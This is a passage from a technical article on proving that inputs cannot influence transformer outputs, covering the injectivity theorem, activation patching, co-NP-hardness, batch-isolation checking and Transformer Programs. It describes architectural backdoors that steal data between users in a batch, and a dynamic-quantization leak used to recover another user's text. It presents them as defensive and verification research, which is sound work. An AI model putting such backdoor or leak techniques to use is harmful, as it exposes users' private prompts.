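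In a second test, the researchers searched where collisions were most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. When they inspected close pairs in two larger models, most were snippets of code that differed only in newlines at the end, yet their states were still different.

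These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the claim about all prompts depends on the theorem. The theorem would hold even if the closest states were only 10^-30 apart, but the tests show that the measured gaps are far larger.

### Where the theorem stops

A computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits, so the possible weight settings form a finite grid, on which "zero volume" has no direct meaning. Von Strauss notes this and also excludes training that clips weights or gradients, projects weights onto a set, or runs in low precision. Large models are commonly trained with clipping and low precision, so the theorem idealizes their training. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that force weights to exactly zero, and these methods can give weight-sparse transformers real gaps in their connections.

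Rounding can create collisions, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions, which is unsurprising because a model with coarse weights still computes finely graded states. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves and found no collisions in the sampled prompts at 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, which leave 16 levels per coordinate, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

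Rounding cannot merge any two states if its step is smaller than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between states and d is the number of coordinates in each state. With 4,096 coordinates, this guarantee requires a step smaller than 1/64 of that distance. The collisions from rounding are scattered coincidences between whole prompts, so they do not establish a no-influence claim. Such a claim would require every replacement of a token to round to the same state in every context.

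The choice of activation function matters more for static analysis. ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones. In the model y = ReLU(w·x), the outputs for x = 1 and x = 2 differ by w if w is positive and are equal if w is negative. The influence is therefore absent for half of all values of w, rather than for all or almost none of them.

Some exact no-influence claims are possible in transformers with ReLU. Suppose normalization without a learned rescaling limits the stream to a root mean square of 1. A vector of 768 coordinates then has a length of at most √768, or about 27.7. A ReLU neuron whose weights have length 1 and whose bias is below −27.7 can never switch on, so an analyst can tell from the weights and bias alone that it is safe to delete. But such a neuron is useless, and most current models do not use ReLU. All 18 models that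 Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use real-analytic activations rather than ReLU.

The theorem is also about states, not the text a user sees. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output distribution, the list of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. The extension does not cover the token that the model picks, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, vast numbers of prompts must lead to the same token. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was always "dog", yet the closest two final states in Mistral 7B were about 3.5 apart.

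Small changes in the scores usually leave the highest-scoring token the same, so an input can have no influence on which token is picked across a whole region of weights. For example, a model with an overwhelming bias towards "the" would pick it whatever the prompt. To establish this lack of influence for a useful model, the analyst would have to prove that no permitted change to the input alters which score is highest, for any setting of the other tokens. If the model instead samples its next token, as chatbots often do, any change in the probabilities counts as an influence.

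### Whether components read what others write

An injective final state does not show that any particular component affects another, because the skip connections could carry a token's identity to the end while most components ignored it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a related question as open: how the recoverable information about the input lies relative to the directions the model uses for prediction. For claims about components, an analyst can start with the read and write matrices.

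Consider two attention heads, A and a later head B, in GPT-2 small. Head A writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and each read matrix of B responds to a 64-dimensional subspace. Setting normalization aside, the direct effect of A on what B reads passes through the product

W_read · W_write,

a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. If all of them are zero, B's read matrix ignores everything A writes. There is plenty of room for this, since a read matrix of this size ignores 704 of the 768 dimensions. But each entry of the product is a sum of 768 terms, and nothing in ordinary training drives all 4,096 sums to exactly zero. By the argument above, almost no weight setting does so.

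Random subspaces give a baseline for the overlap expected without any learned arrangement. Suppose A writes a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Each of the 768 coordinates holds 1/768 of its squared length on average, so any 64 coordinates hold 64/768, or about 8%. The same is true of any 64-dimensional subspace, because one can rotate the coordinates to match it. The mean squared overlap is therefore about 8%, equivalent to a length of about 0.29. Head B has three read matrices, for queries, keys and values. If they read three independent subspaces, 192 dimensions in all, the mean squared overlap rises to 25%.

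Training may push a particular overlap far below or far above the benchmark, and measuring the overlap helps find heads that work together. An overlap of 0.01% would be good evidence that the direct connection matters little, but it would not be exactly zero.

MLPs make it even harder to keep one head's output from influencing another head. The first matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, and for almost every choice of weights, a matrix of this shape maps every non-zero vector to a non-zero vector. The only direction that doesn't affect the MLP is the one that GPT-2's normalization removes by subtracting the mean. Even if A and B used perfectly separate subspaces, an MLP between them would read A's output and could pass its effect on to B.

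### Dormant pathways

The second matrix of the same MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so it must send at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space to zero, whatever its weights. Changing the hidden values along one of those directions has no effect on anything later in the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls such directions causally disconnected. This supports a static no-influence claim about combinations of neurons, but not about any input, because a change to the prompt will almost always move the hidden values in other directions too.

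The paper was a warning about a popular experiment called activation patching. Researchers run a model on one prompt, replace an internal value with its value from another prompt, and see whether the output changes. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can create an influence through a pathway that the model was not using. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with fixed weights:

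h = (x, 0, x)
y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x.

The first hidden value is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on the data but would affect the output if something changed it. Only the third contributes to the output on the data.

The network's hidden values are h = (2, 0, 2) on x = 2 and (6, 0, 6) on x = 6. Suppose we patch values from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The patch splits the change of 4 in h1 equally between the two coordinates, so the hidden values become (4, 2, 2) and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. Replacing h3 with its value from the second run would give the same output, but this patch leaves h3 at 2. It uses the variation in h1, which cannot affect the output, to change h2, which affects the output but does not normally vary with x.

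The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, in which John gives something away and the right last word is "Mary". The researchers patched the layer 8 MLP between versions of a sentence that gave the names in opposite orders. Replacing all of the MLP's hidden values strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Replacing them along a single direction, which an optimizer had chosen for its effect, weakened the preference by 46.7%. The disconnected part of that direction had no effect by itself, and the remaining part weakened the preference by only 13.5%.

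Dormancy matters for no-influence claims because tests on ordinary data cannot distinguish it from a true absence of influence. In the small example, h2's input weight is 0, so one can prove from the weights that h2 is 0 for every possible x. Makelov and colleagues call a direction in a trained transformer dormant if the values it takes on a given set of prompts barely affect the output. A different prompt might still give it a value that affects the output substantially.

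### Deciding the question exactly

An analyst could use a program to check whether an input has any influence in the whole network, instead of inspecting matrices one pair at a time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) determines how hard this is. The problem is to decide whether non-interference holds for a network N in which some inputs are public and the rest are secret.

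The check uses two copies of the network. Both receive the same public input p, but the first receives the secret s and the second receives a separate secret s′:

N1(p, s, s′) = N(p, s)
N2(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′).

The secret has no influence exactly when N1 and N2 compute the same function. Any program that can decide whether two networks are equivalent can therefore decide non-interference, once it is given copies that share the same public inputs.

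Consider the network

N(p, s) = p + ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) − s.

Every weight on s is non-zero, yet the output is always p, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) equals s. The two-copy check detects that s has no influence, which a search for zero weights would miss. Each copy's secret is either negative or not, which makes four cases, and in each case both copies reduce to linear formulas that one can compare. The number of cases becomes a problem in larger networks because every ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 1,000 of them has up to 2^1,000 patterns in a single copy.

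Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU activations, so an efficient method that works for every such network is unlikely to exist. For problems in co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, in this case a pair of inputs that differ only in the secret and give different outputs, but a "yes" answer may have no short proof. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method solves them all.

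Wurm's hardness proof encodes a logical formula, made of m conditions on true-or-false variables, as a network. The network counts how many conditions an assignment satisfies, subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies all m conditions and 0 otherwise. Input values between true and false cannot produce a higher output than true-or-false values can. If all the inputs are secret, non-interference means that the output is constant, which happens exactly when no assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast test for non-interference would therefore also be a fast test for unsatisfiable formulas.

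This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be easy to check. If no path runs from the secret to the output, the path rule immediately rules out influence, however large the network is. The result also concerns ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, not transformers with softmax and tokens. Still, it suggests that a general tool for finding accidental cancellations in large models would need a great deal of computation. The injectivity theorem implies that such a tool would almost never find one in transformers with smooth activations. In the example above, changing the weight on ReLU(s) from 1 to 1.01 is enough to make s influence the output.

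Wurm makes a related objection, that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, typically by a margin too small to matter. People usually want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret. Deciding whether that holds is harder, and Wurm places the problem one level higher in the hierarchy of hard problems. The alternative is to estimate how much information leaks.

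The objection to requiring exactly zero influence is convincing where the wiring permits influence, because training doesn't produce exact zeros there. It has less force where the design itself guarantees zero influence, as with the causal mask, because the exact claim is then true and easy to check.

Whether a margin is too small to matter also depends on what the observer can see. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states of a single layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the state it computes matches the state it was given. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the states at every position, which a chatbot user never gets, but someone who has them can recover the whole prompt from differences that hardly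 affect the model's answer.

### What measurements can replace

Most research on the internals of language models instead measures influence, usually by ablation, in which researchers disable a component and record how much the output changes. The result depends on what they put in the component's place.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared two kinds of ablation in GPT-2 small on prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They divided the model into 24 parts, the attention and the MLP of each layer. The first layer's MLP ranked ninth in importance when they set each part's output at the last position to zero, but first when they swapped in the output from another prompt. In one case, a swap from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the right answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. Replacing that MLP's output with the wrong content did more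 damage than removing it, so a small effect under one kind of ablation is weak evidence of a small effect under another.

Most of the swap's effect was indirect. When Guo and colleagues held the late attention and MLP outputs at their original values, 82% of the disturbance disappeared. An analyst who checked only the direct connection from the first MLP to the output would have missed most of that MLP's influence.

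Circuit studies have a similar problem. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to find the components that matter for six tasks in five models. The sets that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of the methods, the sets for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Circuits also varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A neuron that a circuit leaves out may therefore matter for a different prompt.

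Measurements can still support statistical claims, which static analysis of a standard transformer cannot. If 3,000 independent random prompts show no effect above some threshold, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of prompts from the same source would show one. That may be all an engineer needs to know about ordinary use, but it gives no protection against someone who deliberately searches for an exceptional prompt instead of choosing prompts at random.

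Model owners can also use measurements to decide which components to remove. If disabling a component barely harms the model on any task they care about, they can remove it permanently, and its influence on the new model is then exactly zero. The original model's wiring did not support this claim, and the new model's wiring supports it only for the removed components, because every remaining route between an input and an output can still carry influence.

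## Proving that users in one batch cannot affect each other

A program can prove one useful no-influence claim about ordinary transformers without running them on any data. The claim is that when a server processes several users' prompts together, each user's output depends only on that user's input. Servers do this because graphics processors (GPUs) work more efficiently on many requests at once. The server collects the prompts into a batch, runs the model once on the whole batch, and returns to each user their own part of the result. The claim is non-interference again, with one user's prompt as a and everyone else's as b.

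*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Batch Isolation Checker, a program that checks this requirement. The checker is a response to an attack presented in the same paper, in which someone who can alter a model's architecture before deployment makes it pass data between users in the same batch. The checker reads the model's computation graph, a list of all its operations and the data that flows between them. It certifies the model only if no user's input can reach another user's output.

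### One label per user

The checker labels each user with a number. For every tensor (an array of numbers) in the graph, it creates a shadow tensor of the same shape that holds labels instead of data. Each entry in the shadow tensor records which users might have influenced the corresponding number. At the start, user 1's input has label 1, user 2's has label 2, and so on. The model's weights have a neutral label because they don't depend on any user.

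The checker then goes through the graph in order and works out the labels of each operation's output from the labels of its inputs. The rules are much simpler than the operations themselves:

- A function of a single number, such as ReLU, leaves the label unchanged.
- An addition combines the labels of the two numbers.
- A matrix product, or a maximum over several numbers, combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result.
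- An operation that only rearranges numbers, such as a reshape, rearranges the labels in the same way.

Finally, the checker compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. The model passes if user 1's part of the output has only label 1, user 2's part has only label 2, and so on.

Keeping a full set of labels would take a lot of memory. With 64 users, every number in the model would need 64 yes-or-no entries. Küchler and colleagues noticed that the checker only has to know whether more than one user is involved, and for this the smallest and largest labels are enough. The rule for combining two pairs is

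(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

User 3's data starts with the label (3, 3). Combining it with user 5's data gives (3, 5), and adding user 4's leaves (3, 5) unchanged. The label no longer shows whether user 4 was involved, but this doesn't matter, because the number already depends on two users. The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged.

A separate flag marks random values. Together, the flag and the pair distinguish four states:

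| State | Smallest and largest label |
|---|---|
| Fixed, depends on no user | neutral, no flag |
| Random, depends on no user | neutral, with the flag |
| Depends on one user | equal |
| Depends on several users | smallest below largest |

The flag matters for operations such as lookups. If an operation uses a constant index to look up row 1 of a tensor, the checker can copy that row's labels. If the index is random, the operation might return any row, so the checker has to account for the labels of every row.

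As the checker combines labels, the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. So a number that depends on several users can never regain a single-user label, and no later operation can hide a leak. Like the path rule, this method occasionally raises a false alarm when one user's contributions cancel.

### A worked example

Suppose two users each send a row of two numbers. The model adds the bias (1, 0) to each row, multiplies each row by the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), and takes the maximum of each column across the batch.

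| Step | User 1's row | User 2's row | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (2, 5) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Add the bias | (4, 1) | (3, 5) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Multiply by the matrix | (6, 4) | (13, 3) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
| Maximum across the batch | (13, 4) | (13, 4) | (1, 2) for both |

The first two operations combine each user's numbers only with each other and with weights, so the labels stay separate. In the matrix product, for example, user 1's first result is 4·1 + 1·2 = 6, which uses none of user 2's numbers.

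The maximum combines the users' rows. Its first entry, 13, comes from user 2. Its second entry, 4, is user 1's own number, but it also has the label (1, 2) because user 2 could have changed it by supplying a larger one. The rule detects this implicit flow without comparing the numbers. If the model then divides each row by these maxima, user 1's output has the label (1, 2), and the checker does not certify the model.

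### Results on public models

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files, about a terabyte of data, from 519 repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The files were in ONNX, a standard format that describes a model as a graph of operations. The checker proved that 361 of them keep users separate and found leakage between users in 269. Even the largest models took less than 30 minutes to analyze on a server without a GPU, and each model needs only one analysis for a given set of input sizes.

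The other 1,050 files, 62.5% of the total, got neither verdict. To be analysed, a file had to pass a validity test for the format, and all its tensor sizes had to be fixed. The researchers also had to establish whether the model handled batches and, if so, which dimension of its inputs and outputs separated the users. Finally, the checker needed a label rule for every operation in the graph. A file could drop out at any of these steps, so the lack of a verdict is not evidence of a leak.

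Some of these obstacles came from the scale of the survey. Many files leave the batch size and prompt length open, so Küchler and colleagues had to choose values based on the input names and check special cases by hand. They expect this to be easier for a company that deploys a single model, since its engineers should know what each input means. The company would still need a rule for every operation.

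### Leakage through dynamic quantization

All the leaks came from a single operation, ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*. It performs quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. The operation converts each number in a tensor to a whole number from 0 to 255, using a step size of

scale = (max(0, largest entry) − min(0, smallest entry)) / 255.

This quantization is called dynamic because the model computes the scale from the data as it runs. It uses the largest and smallest entries of the whole tensor, which includes data from every user in the batch.

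Suppose that a batch contains no negative numbers, user 1's row contains 1.04, and the largest number in the batch is user 2's 2.55. The scale is 0.01, so the model stores 1.04 as 104 and reads it back as 1.04. If user 2's number is 25.5 instead, the scale is 0.1, so the model stores user 1's number as 10 and reads it back as 1.0. User 2's data has changed how coarsely the model rounds user 1's data.

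The label rules show only that such an influence is possible, but experiments confirm that it occurs. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained text classifiers and tested each text by swapping the others in its batch while keeping the batch's shape the same. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the tested text's result was identical to the last bit in all 1,080 comparisons on a GPU. With dynamic 8-bit quantization, classifiers based on GPT-2 changed their predicted class in 8 of 384 comparisons with 8 texts per batch, and in 14 of 384 with 256 texts. Classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, hardly changed. Choosing the quantization scale in advance made the results identical again.

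In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this leak to recover nearly all of another user's text in tests with small language models and two requests per batch. Küchler and colleagues had thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. *Quantamination* notes that random variation in real services could make this harder. It also reports that four widely used software frameworks can compute the scale over the whole batch, and that three of them do so by default when this kind of quantization is on.

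Computing a separate scale for each token fixes this. Each maximum then covers only one token's numbers, so the labels of different users never mix. Foerster and colleagues report that this is usually more accurate and can be faster on a GPU, because the processor does not have to search the whole batch for its extremes. The exact guarantee therefore comes with little or no loss of accuracy or speed here.

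### Why the proof works

The proof works because a transformer has no weights that connect one user to another. Write X[b, i, k] for coordinate k of the residual stream at position i in user b's prompt. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Y[b, i, n] = sum over k of X[b, i, k] · W[k, n].

The sum runs over the coordinates k, and b is the same on both sides. Every entry of W may be non-zero, and user 1's result still contains only user 1's numbers. An attention head averages over positions, so it computes

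R[b, i, n] = sum over j of A[b, i, j] · V[b, j, n],

where A holds the attention weights and V the values. Again, b is the same throughout. The softmax denominator adds up scores from a single prompt, and normalization uses the coordinates of a single vector. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because the way they route inputs to separate modules can leak data between users.

The model therefore applies the same function f to each prompt:

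F(X1, X2, ..., XB) = (f(X1), f(X2), ..., f(XB)).

Each user has a separate set of residual streams, and the weights that users share are constants that no prompt can change. The dense matrices that prevent static proofs of other no-influence claims are all inside f, so the checker doesn't need to determine whether f's weights block a path. Training cannot undo the separation between users because no weight connects one user's streams to another's.

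### Limits of the proof

A certificate covers only the input sizes that the checker analysed. A model certified for 8 users and 128 tokens needs another check for 16 users, because its graph might contain an operation that acts differently at that size. Küchler and colleagues recommend checking every variant that a company deploys. The method also excludes models whose tensor sizes depend on the users' data, and it does not cover timing.

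The proof is about the model's graph and assumes that the software around it works correctly, including the code that assembles the batch and the code that stores each user's keys and values between passes. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug let some users see the titles of other users' chats, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Here is a GIFT*. A certificate for the model would not have prevented that bug.

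Shi and colleagues' system, GIFT, tracks labels while the server is running. It records who owns each region of GPU memory and refuses to start an operation that would mix two users' data. Tracking every number separately would be too slow, so the researchers worked out rules in advance, partly by hand, for 29 families of GPU operations, and GIFT applies them to whole rows. For one simple operation on 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, this reduces the tracking from about 1.8 million steps to 129. In their tests, GIFT reduced the maximum request rate a server could handle at the same response time by up to 5%. Like the checker, it does not cover timing or other side channels.

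Rounding leaves a subtler gap, because computers round after each addition and the order of a sum can therefore change its result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *Detent* (2026) explains that serving software chooses its GPU routines partly based on the batch, and different routines add numbers in different orders. The number of other users and the length of their prompts can thus affect a user's output, even when the graph contains no path from their inputs to that output.

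Kasa and colleagues also measured this effect. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size moved probabilities by less than 0.00001 and changed no predicted class in 226,104 comparisons. In a common 16-bit format, the same change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. The effect depends on the shape of the batch rather than on what the other users wrote, and Küchler and colleagues treat shapes as public information. *BlockLock* (2026) removes the effect by fixing the arrangement of the batch around a protected request, so that request's output is identical to the last bit whatever the other requests are. With four requests per batch, this added 0.5–0.8% to the response time of standard batching.

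### The same labels within one prompt

A company might want a similar guarantee within one user's prompt, for example that a document the user pastes in cannot affect how the model follows the company's instructions. Suppose the prompt consists of instructions, a document and a question, in that order, and give them the labels 1, 2 and 3. The labels then spread as follows:

| | Instructions | Document | Question |
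|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| After the first layer | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| After every later layer | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |

One attention layer spreads each label to every position that the causal mask allows. Attention sums over the positions j but not over the users b, so labels don't spread from one user to another. The model starts its answer from the last position of the question, where the vector depends on all three parts. The labels reflect real dependence, since the injectivity theorem shows that changing any token changes the last position's final state for almost every setting of the weights.

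Showing even this much separation requires a rule that accounts for the mask. The general rule for matrix products would combine the labels of all positions and so mark the instructions as influenced by the question. A more precise rule would exclude values whose attention weights the mask fixes at zero.

Quantization can also break the separation that the mask provides. Some methods use one scale for a block of numbers, and if a block contains values from several positions, a later token can change how an earlier token's values are rounded. MatX's *Future leakage in block-quantized attention* describes this problem in training, where it leaks information about later tokens that the model will not have when it generates text.

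Developers can keep the parts of a prompt from affecting each other by running the model on each part separately, as if the parts came from different users. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes RobustRAG, which does this with retrieved passages and then combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages provably cannot change the result. With a majority vote, for instance, if eight out of ten passages lead to "yes", changing one passage cannot make the outcome "no". But a model that reads each passage alone cannot answer a question that requires comparing two of them.

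## Transformer Programs, which divide the residual stream into named variables

Users in a batch stay separate because each has their own residual streams. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) divided a single stream in a similar way. They trained small transformers whose residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own coordinates. Every component reads a few chosen variables and writes its result to a new one. They wanted models that people could convert into readable Python code, but the same restrictions also let an analyst trace which variables can influence which.

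### Gates and slots

The basic kind of variable is categorical, meaning it has one of k values. It takes up k coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The stream at each position starts with two such variables, the token and its position number.

An attention head reads exactly three variables, one each for its key, query and value. It has a gate for each of the three, which is a list with one entry per variable in the stream. One entry is 1 and the rest are 0. If the stream holds m variables and the gate is (π_1, ..., π_m), the read matrix is

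W = [π_1·I, π_2·I, ..., π_m·I],

where I is the k × k identity matrix. With the gate (0, 1, 0), for example, the head receives the second variable unchanged, and exact zeros cut off the other two.

A head in a Transformer Program appends its output to the residual stream as a new variable with its own k coordinates, whereas a standard head adds its output to the existing coordinates. No later component writes to the new variable's coordinates, so it keeps its value. Transformer Programs also omit normalization, which would make each variable depend on the others.

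The stream grows with every head. In a program made only of attention heads, with L layers and H heads per layer, its final width is

(2 + L·H)·k.

A program with two layers of one head each and k = 10 needs 40 coordinates, and one with three layers of eight heads each and k = 8 needs 208. A program with the 12 layers and 12 heads per layer of GPT-2 small and a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 146 × 50,000 = 7.3 million coordinates, while GPT-2 small has 768. For ordinary text, Friedman and colleagues avoid needing so many coordinates by describing each word with several smaller variables. Four variables with 32 values each need 128 coordinates and can distinguish about a million words.

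The design also includes MLPs, each of which reads two variables and writes one, so a lookup table with k² rows describes it completely. A second type of head counts matching positions instead of copying from one of them.

The idea of dedicated slots comes from Tracr, a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformer weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later compiler that also gives each head its own output variable. ALTA's compiled models still use softmax, with a setting that controls how closely it approximates an all-or-nothing choice, so the weights can allow tiny influences that the original program does not have.

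### Hard attention and training

In each attention head of a Transformer Program, every position attends to exactly one position, which Friedman and colleagues call hard attention. The head has a table that pairs every possible query value with one key value. It attends to the closest position whose key matches, or to the first token in the sequence if none match. It then copies the value variable from that position, so its output fits in a categorical variable, which an average of several values would not.

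Gradient descent cannot train gates and tables directly, because it works by small changes and a gate entry is either 0 or 1. During training, each option therefore has an adjustable score. The model adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the scores, divides them by a temperature, and applies softmax to get weights. At high temperatures, a gate passes on a mixture of variables. If two variables' scores differ by 1, then without the noise their weights are 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3. At 0.01, the smaller weight is about 10^-44. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training.

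The last step produces the exact zeros, rather than tiny weights such as 10^-44, by keeping the highest-scoring option for each choice and discarding the others. This is how the design gets around the injectivity theorem, under which ordinary training almost never produces exact zeros.

A fixed procedure then translates the model into a Python program that computes the same outputs. Each head becomes a short function that lists which query value matches which key value. Simple static analysis, such as deleting branches that can never run, shortens the program. It cut the best program for one bracket task from 9,975 lines to 892.

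### Tracing a two-head program backwards

The smallest program in the paper has two layers with one head each. Its input is a start marker followed by alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the program should return the number that followed it. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1.

Head 1 uses position numbers as both keys and queries, and tokens as values. It attends to the previous position, so it outputs the previous token. Head 2 uses the current token as its query, head 1's outputs as keys, and tokens as values. It attends to a position whose previous token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

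| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Head 1's output | – | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

At position 7, the query is "a". Position 2 is the only earlier position where head 1 outputs "a", so head 2 copies the token there, which is 1.

To find everything that can influence head 2's output at some position i, we can start from that output and work backwards:

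- The query is the token at position i.
- The keys are head 1's outputs at earlier positions.
- The values are the tokens at earlier positions.
- Head 1's output at an earlier position j depends on the position numbers up to j, which decide where it attends, and on the tokens before j, which it copies.

This covers all the variables, with the following result:

| Variable | At position i | At earlier positions |
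|---|---|---|
| Token | implicit flow, as the query | explicit flow, as a value; implicit flow, through head 1 |
| Position number | no path | implicit flow, through head 1 |
| Head 1's output | no path | implicit flow, as a key |

The table supports the no-influence claim that changing head 1's output at position i cannot change head 2's output at position i. Head 2 uses head 1's outputs only as keys, and this program's causal mask is stricter than usual because it also prevents a position from attending to itself. We could replace the "2" that head 1 writes at position 7 with any other value, and head 2 would still return 1 there. In a standard transformer, the claim would fail because head 2's query would depend on the whole stream at position 7, including head 1's output.

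The claim depends on the gates and the mask, so it would still hold after any change to the matching tables. The causal mask is known before training starts, but training sets the gates, so an analyst has to get them from the trained model.

The published code contains a quirk that fits this analysis. At position 9, the last in the training sequences, head 1 attends to position 0 instead of position 8. No later position needs this output, and the program still answered every test sequence correctly.

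### From the second head to the answer

Keys affect head 2's output in this trace even though head 2 never copies them. If we change head 1's output at position 2 from "a" to "b", head 2 finds no match at position 7 and copies the start marker instead of the number 1.

Head 2 attends only to position 2 because no closer position matched, so its output also depends on the closer positions. If we change head 1's output at position 4 from "b" to "a", position 4 becomes the closest match and head 2 returns 2. Changing the output at position 1 to "a" would have no effect on this prompt, since position 2 is closer, but it could have an effect on another prompt. A static claim covers all prompts, so it cannot exclude any earlier position. Every token up to position i therefore has a path to head 2's output at position i, as it would in a standard transformer. The named variables rule out influences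 between parts of the model, but in this program they rule out no influence between tokens that the mask doesn't already forbid.

The claim also covers only head 2's output, not the program's answer. After the last layer, a classifier scores each possible answer by adding up contributions from all the variables at that position. Friedman and colleagues describe the whole model as a discrete feature extractor followed by a continuous feature classifier, and the one-hot gates apply only to the extractor. Head 1's output at position 7 can therefore influence the answer without passing through head 2. The weights rule this out only if, for each answer, the classifier gives the same weight to all ten values of head 1's output, most simply zero. Nothing in ordinary training favors such equal weights. One could set them to zero afterwards and measure how much accuracy the program loses, but the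 claim would then be about the edited program.

Depth weakens the separation further. Each head reads three variables, and each of these may come from a head that reads three more. In an attention-only program with 12 layers of 12 heads, a head in the last layer can depend on at most 3 heads in layer 11 and 9 in layer 10, but possibly on every head in layers 1 to 9. The gates therefore guarantee only that at least 12 of the 132 heads in earlier layers have no path to it, whereas all 132 have a path in a standard transformer.

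Trained programs may do better than this worst case. Friedman and colleagues counted which variables the heads read in three-layer programs trained on their algorithmic tasks. On average, a copying head in the third layer read about 1.3 of its three inputs from earlier components. The rest were tokens and position numbers, and a backward trace ends immediately when it reaches one of these.

### Accuracy on small tasks

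Friedman and colleagues first tested the design on seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing a sequence, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks and 98.4% on a sixth. On the seventh, listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency, they got 75.7% right. Standard transformers did better on most tasks.

The results on English text were closer. The first row below gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for finding the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. The other rows give accuracy at classifying short texts. The simple baseline ignores word order.

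| Task | Simple baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The last three rows give little evidence of how much named variables hurt performance, because the baseline ignores word order and still scores within about one point of the program. The first two rows are better tests, and the program scores higher than the standard transformer on one and lower on the other. However, these were small models trained on small datasets, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and at most 64 words per text.

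When Friedman and colleagues increased the maximum length and vocabulary size of the algorithmic tasks from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the programs fell further behind, trailing by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

Training seems to be the main obstacle. Friedman and colleagues wrote down a two-layer program that reverses sequences of any length, but training from random starting values reached only about 24% accuracy at the larger size. When they set the attention gates, the attention tables and the MLP's inputs to the right values by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. Leaving only the MLP's inputs random still gave about 95%, but leaving the second head's gates, its table or the first head's gates random gave between 14% and 44%. Gradient descent was thus least successful at finding the discrete choices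 about attention, including the gates that make static claims possible.

### Later designs

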